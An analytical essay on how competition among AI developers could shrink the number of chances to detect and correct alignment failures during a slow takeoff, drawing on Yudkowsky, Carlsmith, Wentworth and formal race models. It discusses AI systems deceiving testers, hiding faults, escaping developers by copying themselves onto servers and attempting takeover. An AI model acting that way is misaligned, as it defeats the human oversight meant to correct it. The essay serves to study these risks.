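# Competitive pressure and the chances to correct AI mistakes in a slow takeoff

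## What the claim says and what it replaces

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AI systems that do most intellectual work better than people can. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last. A fast takeoff would take days to months, too little time for society to respond. A slow takeoff would take years, and people would widely use weaker systems before anyone built the stronger ones.

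Developers have to solve the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the main argument that failure could be catastrophic and breaks it into six premises. The background picture is that agents much more intelligent than people are dangerous to create. If their objectives are bad, they would plausibly have reason to seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any objective. Once an AI system has taken power, people may be unable to withdraw it and fix the fault.

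Engineers usually handle mistakes through a correction loop. Someone notices a failure, someone finds the cause and repairs it, and then everyone who needs the repair adopts it. A correction opportunity is a chance to complete that loop before the next dangerous step. A fast takeoff would offer almost no such opportunities. Competitive pressure is the loss a firm or state expects if it moves more slowly or more carefully than its rivals. The claim is that this pressure could leave similarly few correction opportunities in a slow takeoff.

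### The older argument: one critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the older argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned one would kill everybody. Running a system would count as such a try if it could design molecular machinery and had permission to build it, or if it could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

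Yudkowsky grants that researchers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems before a critical failure, but he argues that they can't learn from the failure itself because nobody would survive to run the next experiment. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle. He guesses that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

Speed makes all this worse. Yudkowsky thought fast capability gains were likely, and he expected them to break many of the properties that alignment had relied on at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution, where natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring. For most of human history, what people wanted stayed roughly in line with that. Then many technologies, including contraception, arrived in a short period, and the two diverged. If AI development goes the same way, researchers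 will face most of the hard problems together, without time to finish a correction loop between them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a division between Before and After. Commenters on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quote the book's definition, in which an AI system Before is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could not safely test. The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. He knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so the trial reveals little about what he would do with an army.

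### What a slow takeoff changes

This argument does not depend entirely on a fast takeoff. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) complains that people keep hearing "one shot" as a claim about sudden jumps. His counterexample is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its borders before the Second World War. German troops came through the Ardennes forest in a continuous process, battalion by battalion, and France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

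He also describes Viking 1, a Mars lander designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant for the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates needed to correct the mistake.

Without a fast takeoff, the last step is still untestable, but the older argument no longer gives a reason to think that people will reach it with so little practice. In a text that he and Yudkowsky discussed in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so on this definition AI has already transformed the economy before the most extreme period begins. Yudkowsky instead expected growth to stay ordinary until the world abruptly ended.

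If Christiano is right about the pace, there will be years of lesser failures to learn from. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote his reply to Yudkowsky that researchers can learn a lot about alignment through ordinary trial and error. They also quote Sam Marks, who points out that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, adds that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over, and learn from those attempts. He also notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough. He thinks a core part of the worry is whether anyone can do the same for AI.

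The disagreement is about how far lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* expects a long sequence of models, each already in use and a little more capable than the last. On this view, the final model could catch people by surprise only if the earlier ones had hidden their intentions with complete success while still failing at plenty of other tasks. Someone replies in the same thread that a model that can't yet take over has every reason to behave well, so monitoring methods are really tested only once a takeover is possible, and nobody can repeat that test after failing it. Both sides have a point, but neither quantifies how much carries over, which would settle the disagreement.

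More relevant here, the same researcher concedes that people might "explain away" the failures they see. Humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all," rather than missing its only one. Competition is a reason that might happen.

### The replacement, premise by premise

Stated in full, the argument from competition is this:

1. AI systems will fail in visible and survivable ways during the takeoff.
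2. Correcting a failure takes time and money.
3. A firm or state that spends either loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. So developers will complete few corrections before a failure that nobody can undo.

People who welcome a slow takeoff count on survivable failures coming first. Each such failure is a warning sign if it shows that a larger one may follow. Yudkowsky doubts how useful these signs will be. In the 2021 exchange, he imagined an AI system that partly understands its situation and avoids doing anything its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely congratulate themselves on a well-behaved system.

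Correcting AI mistakes almost inevitably requires some sacrifice, but how much is less clear. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in making a system safe, compared with an unsafe equivalent. If the tax is one per cent of a training budget, most companies would probably accept it, if only to keep their customers and stay out of court. If it is a hundred times the computing power and three more years of tests, a company that accepts it has more or less left the market.

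Most of the dispute is about rivals. Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of the premise that competition makes it hard to slow down. In his story, if the operators get scared and stop, somebody else goes ahead anyway. *AGI Ruin* roughly estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. But he uses rivals to set a deadline for the final step, while in the slow-takeoff argument they do damage each time a developer has to choose between finishing a correction and shipping the next model. The premise could also be false for long periods, since a developer with a comfortable lead can wait, and a rule that binds everyone equally doesn't make anyone fall behind.

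Competition could remove correction opportunities through three channels, and each breaks the loop at a different stage.

- In a race, developers release the next system before they have diagnosed what went wrong with the last one.
- Where the alignment tax is high, a repair exists and developers leave it out, because whoever adopts it ends up with a slower or more expensive product than its competitors.
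- Through delegation, which means handing decisions or work to AI systems so that people no longer check each step, companies save on labour and lose the people who would have noticed the failure.

The premises support the view that developers will make fewer corrections than they would without rivals. The conclusion is stronger, because "few" has to mean fewer than the problem requires, and nobody knows how many it requires. One of Yudkowsky's defenders makes the same point against his critics with the example that telling someone paintings bring in money doesn't answer whether the month's paintings will cover the rent. The point also applies to the argument from competition, since showing that competition prevents some corrections doesn't show that too few remain.

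The argument also holds only if some future failure is irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings more money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. *A non-review* objects that experience with AI so far does not look like a ladder with one fatal rung.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the useful point that arguments like this one need separate evidence for an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to intervene and the loss of any way to recover. Evidence for one of these events is not evidence for the whole chain. The paper describes the underlying problem as a gap, G = C − K, where C stands for the AI capabilities that matter and K for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain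 and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens whenever C grows faster than K.

Competition could widen the gap between AI capabilities and human control by speeding up work on capabilities and drawing time and money away from control. But neither capabilities nor control has an agreed scale, and as the two authors point out, a widening gap may still leave a safe margin. They add that delegating decisions to AI leads to a permanent loss of control only if people also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back.

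### Who holds which position

The people in this debate do not divide neatly into two camps. Yudkowsky and Soares think the one-critical-try argument applies at any speed of takeoff, and they want all efforts to build thinking machines suspended, according to Lawfare's discussion of the book. Carlsmith takes the danger of power-seeking AI seriously but still expects people to learn from failures short of catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine can kill them all, so a cautious racer must keep up with the others while avoiding the mines. This is very close to the argument from competition, but in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* he rejects the view that humanity is doomed if transformative AI comes soon.

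*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) makes the fullest case for the other side. It reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning without fully endorsing it. The central idea, quoted from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is that a slower takeoff leaves more time to work out safety empirically and to adapt. Researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, governments could regulate in response to what they saw, and each generation of models could help align the next. This use of AI systems to do alignment research or to check other AI systems is called AI-assisted alignment.

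Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a developer's version of the same hope. Even without a solution to alignment, the company could make it a top priority to catch misaligned models and change course, much as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter.

The 2023 case relies heavily on the assumption that leading developers, though rivals, can coordinate and slow down once a system is clearly dangerous. Deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up is called pacing. The case treats pacing as feasible partly because there were then only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, and all of them were Western. Their number was expected to grow and commercial incentives to strengthen, which led to the conclusion that it was better to go through the takeoff early. Someone who expects competition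 to prevent pacing can accept nearly everything else in the case and still be worried.

### What evidence can test each premise

The incidents that AI developers disclose can show whether failures appear early and in a form people recognise. Histories of problems that came with long warning, such as climate change and pandemics, can show what people do once they recognise a warning. Technical measurements of the alignment tax and estimates of how long a correction loop takes help estimate what developers give up to correct a failure. Experiments on AI-assisted alignment offer evidence on whether the loop can be shortened.

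The premise about rivals has the widest range of evidence. Formal models can show under what conditions a careful competitor loses, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments can test whether people in such a position take the risk. Statistics from other industries can show whether firms under competitive pressure have more accidents, and the history of state programmes can show whether governments behave differently from firms. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but it covers a few companies over a few years.

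Investigations of engineering disasters come closest to testing the conclusion, since they can establish whether an organisation knew of a fault and went ahead because a competitor was close behind. But somebody survived each of those disasters to investigate it, so they cannot show whether a failure of advanced AI would be beyond repair. That has to be judged by conceptual argument and by extrapolation from weaker systems, and it is disputed whether any such extrapolation holds for advanced AI.

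## How many corrections fit into a slow takeoff

People's chances to fix AI mistakes depend on how many correction loops they can complete before a step that nobody can undo. Debates about takeoff speed are usually about months and years, but the number of loops also depends on how long each one takes. Five years is enough time for twenty three-month loops, but only one four-year loop.

The number of correction opportunities is N = W / L, rounded down. W is the window between the first failure that people can learn from and the first one they can't recover from. L is the length of one correction loop, from a failure until everyone who needs the repair has it. A fast takeoff makes W very short. Competition shortens W by less, but it can also lengthen L.

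A long window for correcting a mistake doesn't help if nobody detects the mistake. *Irretrievability* gives the example of the Mars Observer, a NASA probe launched in 1992 that flew for eleven months and went silent three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had most of a year to respond, but no sensor showed that anything was wrong.

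One reader of the same essay uses an asteroid heading for Earth to distinguish a time limit from a critical try. If people can send missions to deflect it, they may have time for two attempts, one or none, depending on how fast they work. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, even if they build it sooner. Competition affects the number of missions much more than it affects the shield.

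Yudkowsky would say that counting missions misses the point. *Irretrievability* compares designing an athletic shoe, which a company can do over and over, with founding the shoe company, which happens only once. Small recoverable errors along the way don't make the whole venture recoverable. That's right, and it's consistent with N, which counts the practice people get before the irreversible step, not their chances to repeat that step.

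The time between failures matters as well as their number. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith imagines one AI agent escaping from its developer and copying itself onto servers in one country, and a second agent later doing the same elsewhere independently. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second one begins, but if they are a few days apart, people have to deal with both at once. He adds that a long period is also dangerous if people don't use it to correct anything, because AI systems could then disempower humanity through attempts that don't need to happen at the same time.

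### What competition does to each stage of the loop

Competition may help at the beginning. Companies racing for customers release weak systems to many people early, and more users find more faults. AI can also speed up the search. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such faults without human help. Anthropic's partners had used the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. But a disclosed vulnerability stays dangerous on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix, so faster discovery may only shift the delay from finding faults to installing fixes.

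Rivalry starts to slow corrections at the diagnosis stage. A company that works out why its model misbehaved has usually learned something about how to build models, and it may not want to share that or publicise the misbehaviour. If four companies keep their findings to themselves, each has to make the discovery separately, and the loop lasts until the slowest company has made it.

Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that at least two people had worked out, in classified Soviet reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Officials thought the technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals instead forbade operators to let the reactor get close to those conditions. But the control room didn't display the value operators needed to follow that rule. If the account is accurate,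 cost stopped the correction process after the diagnosis and before the repair. No competitor was involved, but competition makes such costs harder to bear.

Adoption is probably the slowest stage, because it depends on people who had no part in finding the fault. The best evidence on how fast a repair would have to spread comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares them with the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the open models have been four months behind on average.

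If a frontier developer finds that a new level of capability brings a new kind of failure, it has roughly four months to fix it before models at that level are available to everyone. After that, people can download models without the fix, and the developer can't recall them. The estimate is a rough guide, since two models with the same overall score may fail in different ways.

How much one holdout matters depends on the failure. If a faulty model harms only its own customers, the other companies have completed their correction loops and can move on. But if a single faulty model could do irreversible damage to everyone, the loop isn't complete until every company has adopted the repair, which may never happen.

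### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that a slow takeoff with little competition lasts 60 months and that each correction loop takes 12 months, which gives five opportunities for correction. Competition then shortens the takeoff to 36 months, because companies spend more on capabilities and release sooner. It also lengthens the loop to 18 months, because they share less and adopt repairs later. That leaves two opportunities, and a takeoff of three months would leave none.

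Suppose also that each loop has a 50 per cent chance of solving a given problem. The chance of at least one success in N loops is then 1 − 0.5^N. The last column multiplies each result by 0.8, on the more pessimistic assumption that 20 per cent of problems can't be solved by iteration.

| Scenario | Window (months) | Loop (months) | Opportunities | Chance of at least one success | Chance if 20% of problems resist iteration |
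|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, little competition | 60 | 12 | 5 | 97% | 78% |
| Competition shortens the window only | 36 | 12 | 3 | 88% | 70% |
| Competition lengthens the loop only | 60 | 18 | 3 | 88% | 70% |
| Competition does both | 36 | 18 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Fast takeoff | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Competition removes three of the five opportunities, which lowers the chance of success from 97 to 75 per cent and raises the chance of failure eightfold, from 3 to 25 per cent. Alignment may also involve more than one problem. If developers had to solve ten separate problems, each with its own series of loops, the chance of solving all ten would be about 73 per cent with five opportunities per problem and 6 per cent with two.

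The example counts only back-to-back loops, and this count may be too low because teams can work on different faults at the same time. It also treats the loops as independent, which they are not. If the even odds reflect doubt about whether the whole approach can ever work, the five attempts will tend to fail together, and having more of them helps less. Hurrying may also make the work worse. If competition lowered each loop's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in two loops would be 51 per cent instead of 75.

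On these numbers, competition only partly reproduces the effect of a fast takeoff. It makes correction harder, whereas a three-month takeoff makes it impossible, and policy can reduce the difficulty. Suppose a rule requiring companies to share their diagnoses brought the loop back from 18 months to 12. The 36-month window would then allow three opportunities instead of two. To get the third through pacing alone, with the loop still at 18 months, governments or companies would have to extend the window to 54 months, so shortening the loop by six months would add as many opportunities as an 18-month delay.

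In the three-month takeoff, people would have to shorten the loop to a quarter of its length to get even one chance to correct a mistake. Supporters of AI-assisted alignment hope for this kind of speed-up.

Competition can still reduce the number of corrections to zero by making the correction loop longer than the window. A single developer that doesn't adopt the repair is enough if its system alone could cause the catastrophe. So competition can have the same effect as a fast takeoff in some cases, depending mostly on how many developers have to adopt the repair.

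### Failures that stay hidden

The 20 per cent in the last column simplifies a long dispute about how far trial and error can go. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) observes that most technical fields progress through correction loops. He thinks humanity probably survives if alignment works the same way, and therefore that researchers should concentrate on how the process could break down. Two possible causes are fast takeoff and a model that behaves well in order to deceive its testers, but most of the essay is about simpler ones.

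Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop the software from reporting errors, so customers have as much trouble as before but nobody hears about it. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect on AI. In this common training method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Some faults disappear, but others survive in forms that the raters overlook. This can happen even if the model is too weak to plan deception.

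Competition makes this worse in a way the table doesn't show. A company in a hurry has an incentive to call a fault fixed once it stops showing up, because looking for the cause takes longer. The loop then looks short and successful, but the fault is still there and harder to find than before. Wentworth considers this one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail. In his account, a developer sees some problems in advance and trains the AI until those problems are no longer easy to see.

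He considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and we are still here. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. On this view, hiding problems is common and becomes fatal only when combined with an irreversible failure.

In other cases nobody hides the problem, but people don't know to look for it. Wentworth's example is an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use, which works perfectly in every test. Its owner never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb, and by the time anyone does, the plans have spread across the internet. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but whose harm to people took decades of large-scale use to show. No window in the table is long enough to notice and correct a mistake that slow to appear, with or without competition.

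Sometimes a test gives the same result for success and failure. Wentworth quotes Christiano on the difference between persuading a man called Bob to vote for Alice and helping him work out whether he should. Trial and error will show what persuades Bob but not whether he has become any wiser, since he may react the same way to a persuasive adviser and a good one.

The usual reply is that a slow takeoff reveals such problems early. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) predicts that many aspects of the alignment problem will first appear in systems too weak to threaten anyone's survival, and that industry will put a lot of work into them. The essay also expects companies to adopt simple versions of many safety techniques without prompting, such as using current models to help evaluate new ones. Even so, it raises the concern that the people in charge won't be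 cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Competition is an obvious reason they might not.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* sees reason for hope whether a type of misalignment appears early or late. If it appears early, researchers can study it, although the lessons may not carry over to stronger systems. If it appears late, people can get a lot of useful work out of earlier AI systems first. I think this argument works for failures that people can see, but it doesn't cover faults that are present early and go unnoticed, which are the ones Wentworth is worried about.

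*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to Wentworth. It imagines a roughly human-level AI running as thousands of copies, with reasoning that people can read and many specialists examining its internal workings. The developers want to improve it step by step until it is fully corrigible, meaning it reliably accepts correction and shutdown. The essay agrees with Wentworth that this would probably fail, and disagrees only with the claim that anyone can know this in advance.

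It gives rough odds, described as thinking out loud, that each of three problems ruins the project: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what the developers should aim at. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. These odds leave out race dynamics.

Wentworth replied that training can reward a model for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for faults, but can't reward it for actually searching, and that faking the search may well be easier. The essayist answered with the case of a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly either, but harder questions and closer supervision provide evidence of it. Wentworth still disagreed because, in his experience, people who measure something easy in place of something hard tend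 to misunderstand how the two are connected, so they may not even update in the right direction.

When asked whether other fields make progress despite such problems, he mostly said no, but he made an exception for markets in which enough buyers can recognise a fault. Competition therefore gives companies strong reasons to fix faults that customers notice and will pay to avoid, such as a chatbot inventing references, but much weaker reasons to look for faults that no customer would ever see.

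The dispute also affects how much competition matters. If iteration can solve every problem, going from five opportunities to two lowers the chance of fixing a problem by 22 percentage points in the example. If iteration can't solve 85 per cent of problems, the drop is about 3 points, because the extra opportunities would have achieved little anyway. Someone as pessimistic as Wentworth therefore has less reason to worry about competition in particular. People who expect trial and error to work should worry most, since they are counting on having enough opportunities for it.

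### How quickly frontier models replace one another

Nobody can observe the window yet, but the time between model releases can be calculated. The intervals below use Epoch AI's release dates up to June 2026. They cover the main general-purpose models of three frontier developers, excluding smaller versions and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Developer | Successive models | Days between releases |
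|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 98, 28, 84, 49 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 (May 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 154, 93 |

OpenAI releases a new model every 65 days on average, and Anthropic every 74. At that pace, a company that needed 12 months to correct a failure would release about five more models before it finished. Different companies also tend to release models close together. In November 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within eleven days.

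A release isn't necessarily dangerous. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower on the Epoch index than GPT-5 had three months earlier, and a new model can bring users a fix. Frequent small releases may even suit someone who believes in iteration, because each one is an experiment that differs only a little from the last. The danger arises when capabilities build up over several releases before anyone has finished diagnosing the problems in the first. The score rose by almost nine points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. By comparison, Edwards and Emberson put the whole gap between open and closed models at eight points.

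More releases also mean more chances for something to go badly wrong. A reader of *Irretrievability* observes that getting through one critical try doesn't end the danger, because stronger systems will bring others like it. If seventeen future models each carried a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible failure, the combined risk would be about 16 per cent.

Seventeen models have led the Epoch index since GPT-4. Epoch AI measured how long each one led before a later release beat its score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. A developer that held back its next model for a 12-month correction could expect about seven new leaders in that time.

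The figure probably exaggerates how closely companies are racing. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that the lead has "changed hands" 17 times, but the old and new leaders were often from the same company. Among OpenAI's models, for example, o1-mini lost first place to o1, o3-pro to GPT-5, and GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro.

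If leads are counted by company instead of by model, Epoch's dates and scores put OpenAI ahead from 10 June to 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That lead of 161 days is more than three times the median for a single model, but less than half of a 12-month loop. Whether OpenAI could have used those days for corrections depends on how much it would have lost by falling to second place, which a benchmark index doesn't measure.

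## Formal models of AI races

The argument from competition assumes that a careful developer loses ground to careless ones, and that this makes everyone careless. Economists and political scientists have worked out when competition has this effect. They specify what each competitor wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. In some of these models everyone cuts safety, but in others the same competitors choose not to, without anyone forcing them.

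### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

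A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes disaster more likely, by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety and the risk is zero.

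The risk therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams. It falls as μ rises, because a large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. If μ is close to zero, every team drops all precautions.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the risks. If all teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas when μ = 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

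| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

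The result on information oddly suggests that teams are safest when they know least. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that public information is usually less risky than private information. In its model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, and the first effect is usually larger. According to a summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the exception is a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

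The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues also find that public information can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private information. I wouldn't base secrecy policy on either model, because whether secrecy is safer depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

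A bigger limitation is that each team in the original model chooses its safety level only once. Teams can't watch their rivals, respond to them or revise their choice, so the model excludes most of what people hope for from a slow takeoff.

### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their development speeds at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability A is its speed added up over time, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm's capability.

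No disaster can occur while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, λ, the rate at which a disaster arrives. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow with the distance between the frontier and the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own progress and A_j is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, a firm's profits rise more from its own progress than they fall from the same amount of progress by its rival. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

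In one example, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and r = 0.15, and time is measured in years. Both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g and never cross the threshold, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, the multiple is 1/(r − α + β + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

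Both firms therefore prefer pacing to racing once λ reaches (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05. But racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α = 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh derive these two cutoffs for firms whose choices depend only on current capabilities and the current threshold.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing |
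|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | Racing only | 33% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing | 39% |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing | 63% |
| 0.15 | 5 | 10 | Racing and pacing | 78% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing only | 86% |

Between the cutoffs, two firms can keep racing even though both would be better off pacing. At a hazard of 0.15, they lose half the value of their businesses by racing instead of pacing.

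The two cutoffs differ only because a rival's progress harms a firm. If a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing to speed g for a short time avoids the hazard λ for that time but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each also gains (1 − g)β because its rival advances more slowly, so each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β). The difference is (1 − g)β, or 0.10 here. A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down alone, since the rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

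The first row of the table worries me more than the gap. At a hazard of 0.04, both firms prefer to race despite a one in three chance of disaster within ten years, because disaster costs them only their profits. They have no coordination problem to solve, so even firms that coordinate perfectly could take risks that nobody else would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society.

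Even between the cutoffs, pacing may not give firms the highest payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on a rival's past behavior. When r + λ is less than α, which holds here for any hazard below 0.15, some of these equilibria give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. In these cases, the firms take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come.

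Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Once the frontier is above the threshold, two equally advanced firms have to pause until safety catches up, and they are exposed to the hazard while they wait. In the example, at a hazard of 0.10, pausing is worth it only if the frontier is less than about 1.6 units above the threshold (a pause of up to 3.2 years). Two firms that race from the threshold reach that point in 3.2 years, and after that they would rather keep racing than pause, even if they trusted each other completely. A slow takeoff gives firms time to agree to pause, but they can lose their reason to agree if they spend that time racing.

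Faster safety progress can discourage racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10. This result assumes that the hazard starts at its full level as soon as firms cross the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also study a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. In that case the cutoffs never fall to zero, even when safety progresses almost as fast as a racing firm, because racing then takes firms only slightly over the threshold and the risk stays small for a long time. With the profit figures above, racing would always remain an equilibrium if the hazard grew by less than 0.015 per unit of distance.

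Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In one version of the model, a firm's new capabilities become visible, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag, so a firm that breaks the pace can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is under about 5.8 years at a hazard of 0.10, or under one year at a hazard of 0.06. A lag of six months, which seems more realistic for AI companies, raises the lowest hazard at which pacing is possible only from 0.05 to about 0.055. The effect is small with these numbers, but it would be larger if firms gained more from a head start. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

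### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each hunter prefers to help catch the stag if the other will, but chases a hare alone if he expects the other not to, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The game in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a stag hunt between the paper's two cutoffs. If the lag in detecting a rival's progress is too long, the game becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma, since both firms would still prefer pacing but can't sustain it.

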